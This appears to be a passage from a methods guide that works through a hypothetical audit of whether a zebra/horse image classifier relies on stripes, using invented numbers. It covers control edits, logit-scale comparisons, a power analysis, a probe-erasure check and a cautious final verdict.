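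An effect that appears in only one category may come from the scale of the scores. The same change in the raw score, or logit, moves a score near 0 or 1 less than a score near 0.5. For example, an increase of about 0.4 in the logit raises a score of 0.50 to 0.60, but a score of 0.02 only to 0.03. Comparing logits shows whether the categories differ apart from this.

If a control edit, such as changing the jacket colour, moves the score as much as changing the hair does, editing artifacts are probably affecting the score.

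### A stripe audit from start to verdict

Suppose a wildlife survey uses a classifier with separate labels for zebras and horses, and its owners want to know whether it relies on stripes. The numbers that follow are invented.

In this plan, the smallest difference in "zebra" score that matters is 0.05. The same editor gives every animal four coats: plain, spotted, striped, and striped with light and dark swapped. Spots are the main control because they change the coat as much as stripes do. Swapping the stripes changes nearly every pixel of the coat but leaves the animal striped, so it shows how the classifier reacts to redrawing. The main comparison is stripes minus spots, separately for zebras and horses. Because there are two tests, the intervals are 97.5% after Bonferroni correction. If the standard deviation is 0.2, about 200 animals of each kind give an 80% chance of confirming an effect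 of 0.05 and of refuting one if there is none.

In the dry run, the test finds a strong effect in a network trained on randomly labeled images with stripes painted on one class, and no effect in a network for which stripes were unrelated to the label. The auditors then edit 420 zebra images and 260 horse images to get 200 of each that pass the visual check. The classifier's average "zebra" scores are as follows.

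| Coat | Zebras | Horses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Spotted | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Striped | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Striped, light and dark swapped | 0.92 | 0.12 |

For zebras, stripes raise the score by 0.19 more than spots do, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.23. Swapping light and dark changes the score by only 0.01, so redrawing the coat doesn't explain the effect. For horses, the difference between stripes and spots is 0.01, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.03, which lies between the limits. Compared with a plain coat, stripes raise the horses' score by 0.09 and spots raise it by 0.08. The scale doesn't explain the contrast between zebras and horses, since the gap between stripes and spots in logits is about 1.5 for zebras and 0.1 for horses.

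A probe can predict stripes from a late layer's activations with 97% accuracy, but erasing the probe's direction lowers the zebras' score by only 0.02. This seems to conflict with the results of the edits, but the erasure was incomplete, because stripes can still be predicted with 90% accuracy by a new probe trained on the altered activations. The small drop is therefore not evidence against the edit results.

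The auditors also compare the original photos for the 220 failed zebra edits with those for the 200 successful ones. Most of the failed edits used photos of zebras seen from the front or partly hidden by bushes, while nearly all the successful ones used side views. The auditors therefore report that the classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras seen from the side, that its response to patterned horses is not specific to stripes, and that they could not determine whether it relies on stripes when zebras are partly hidden.
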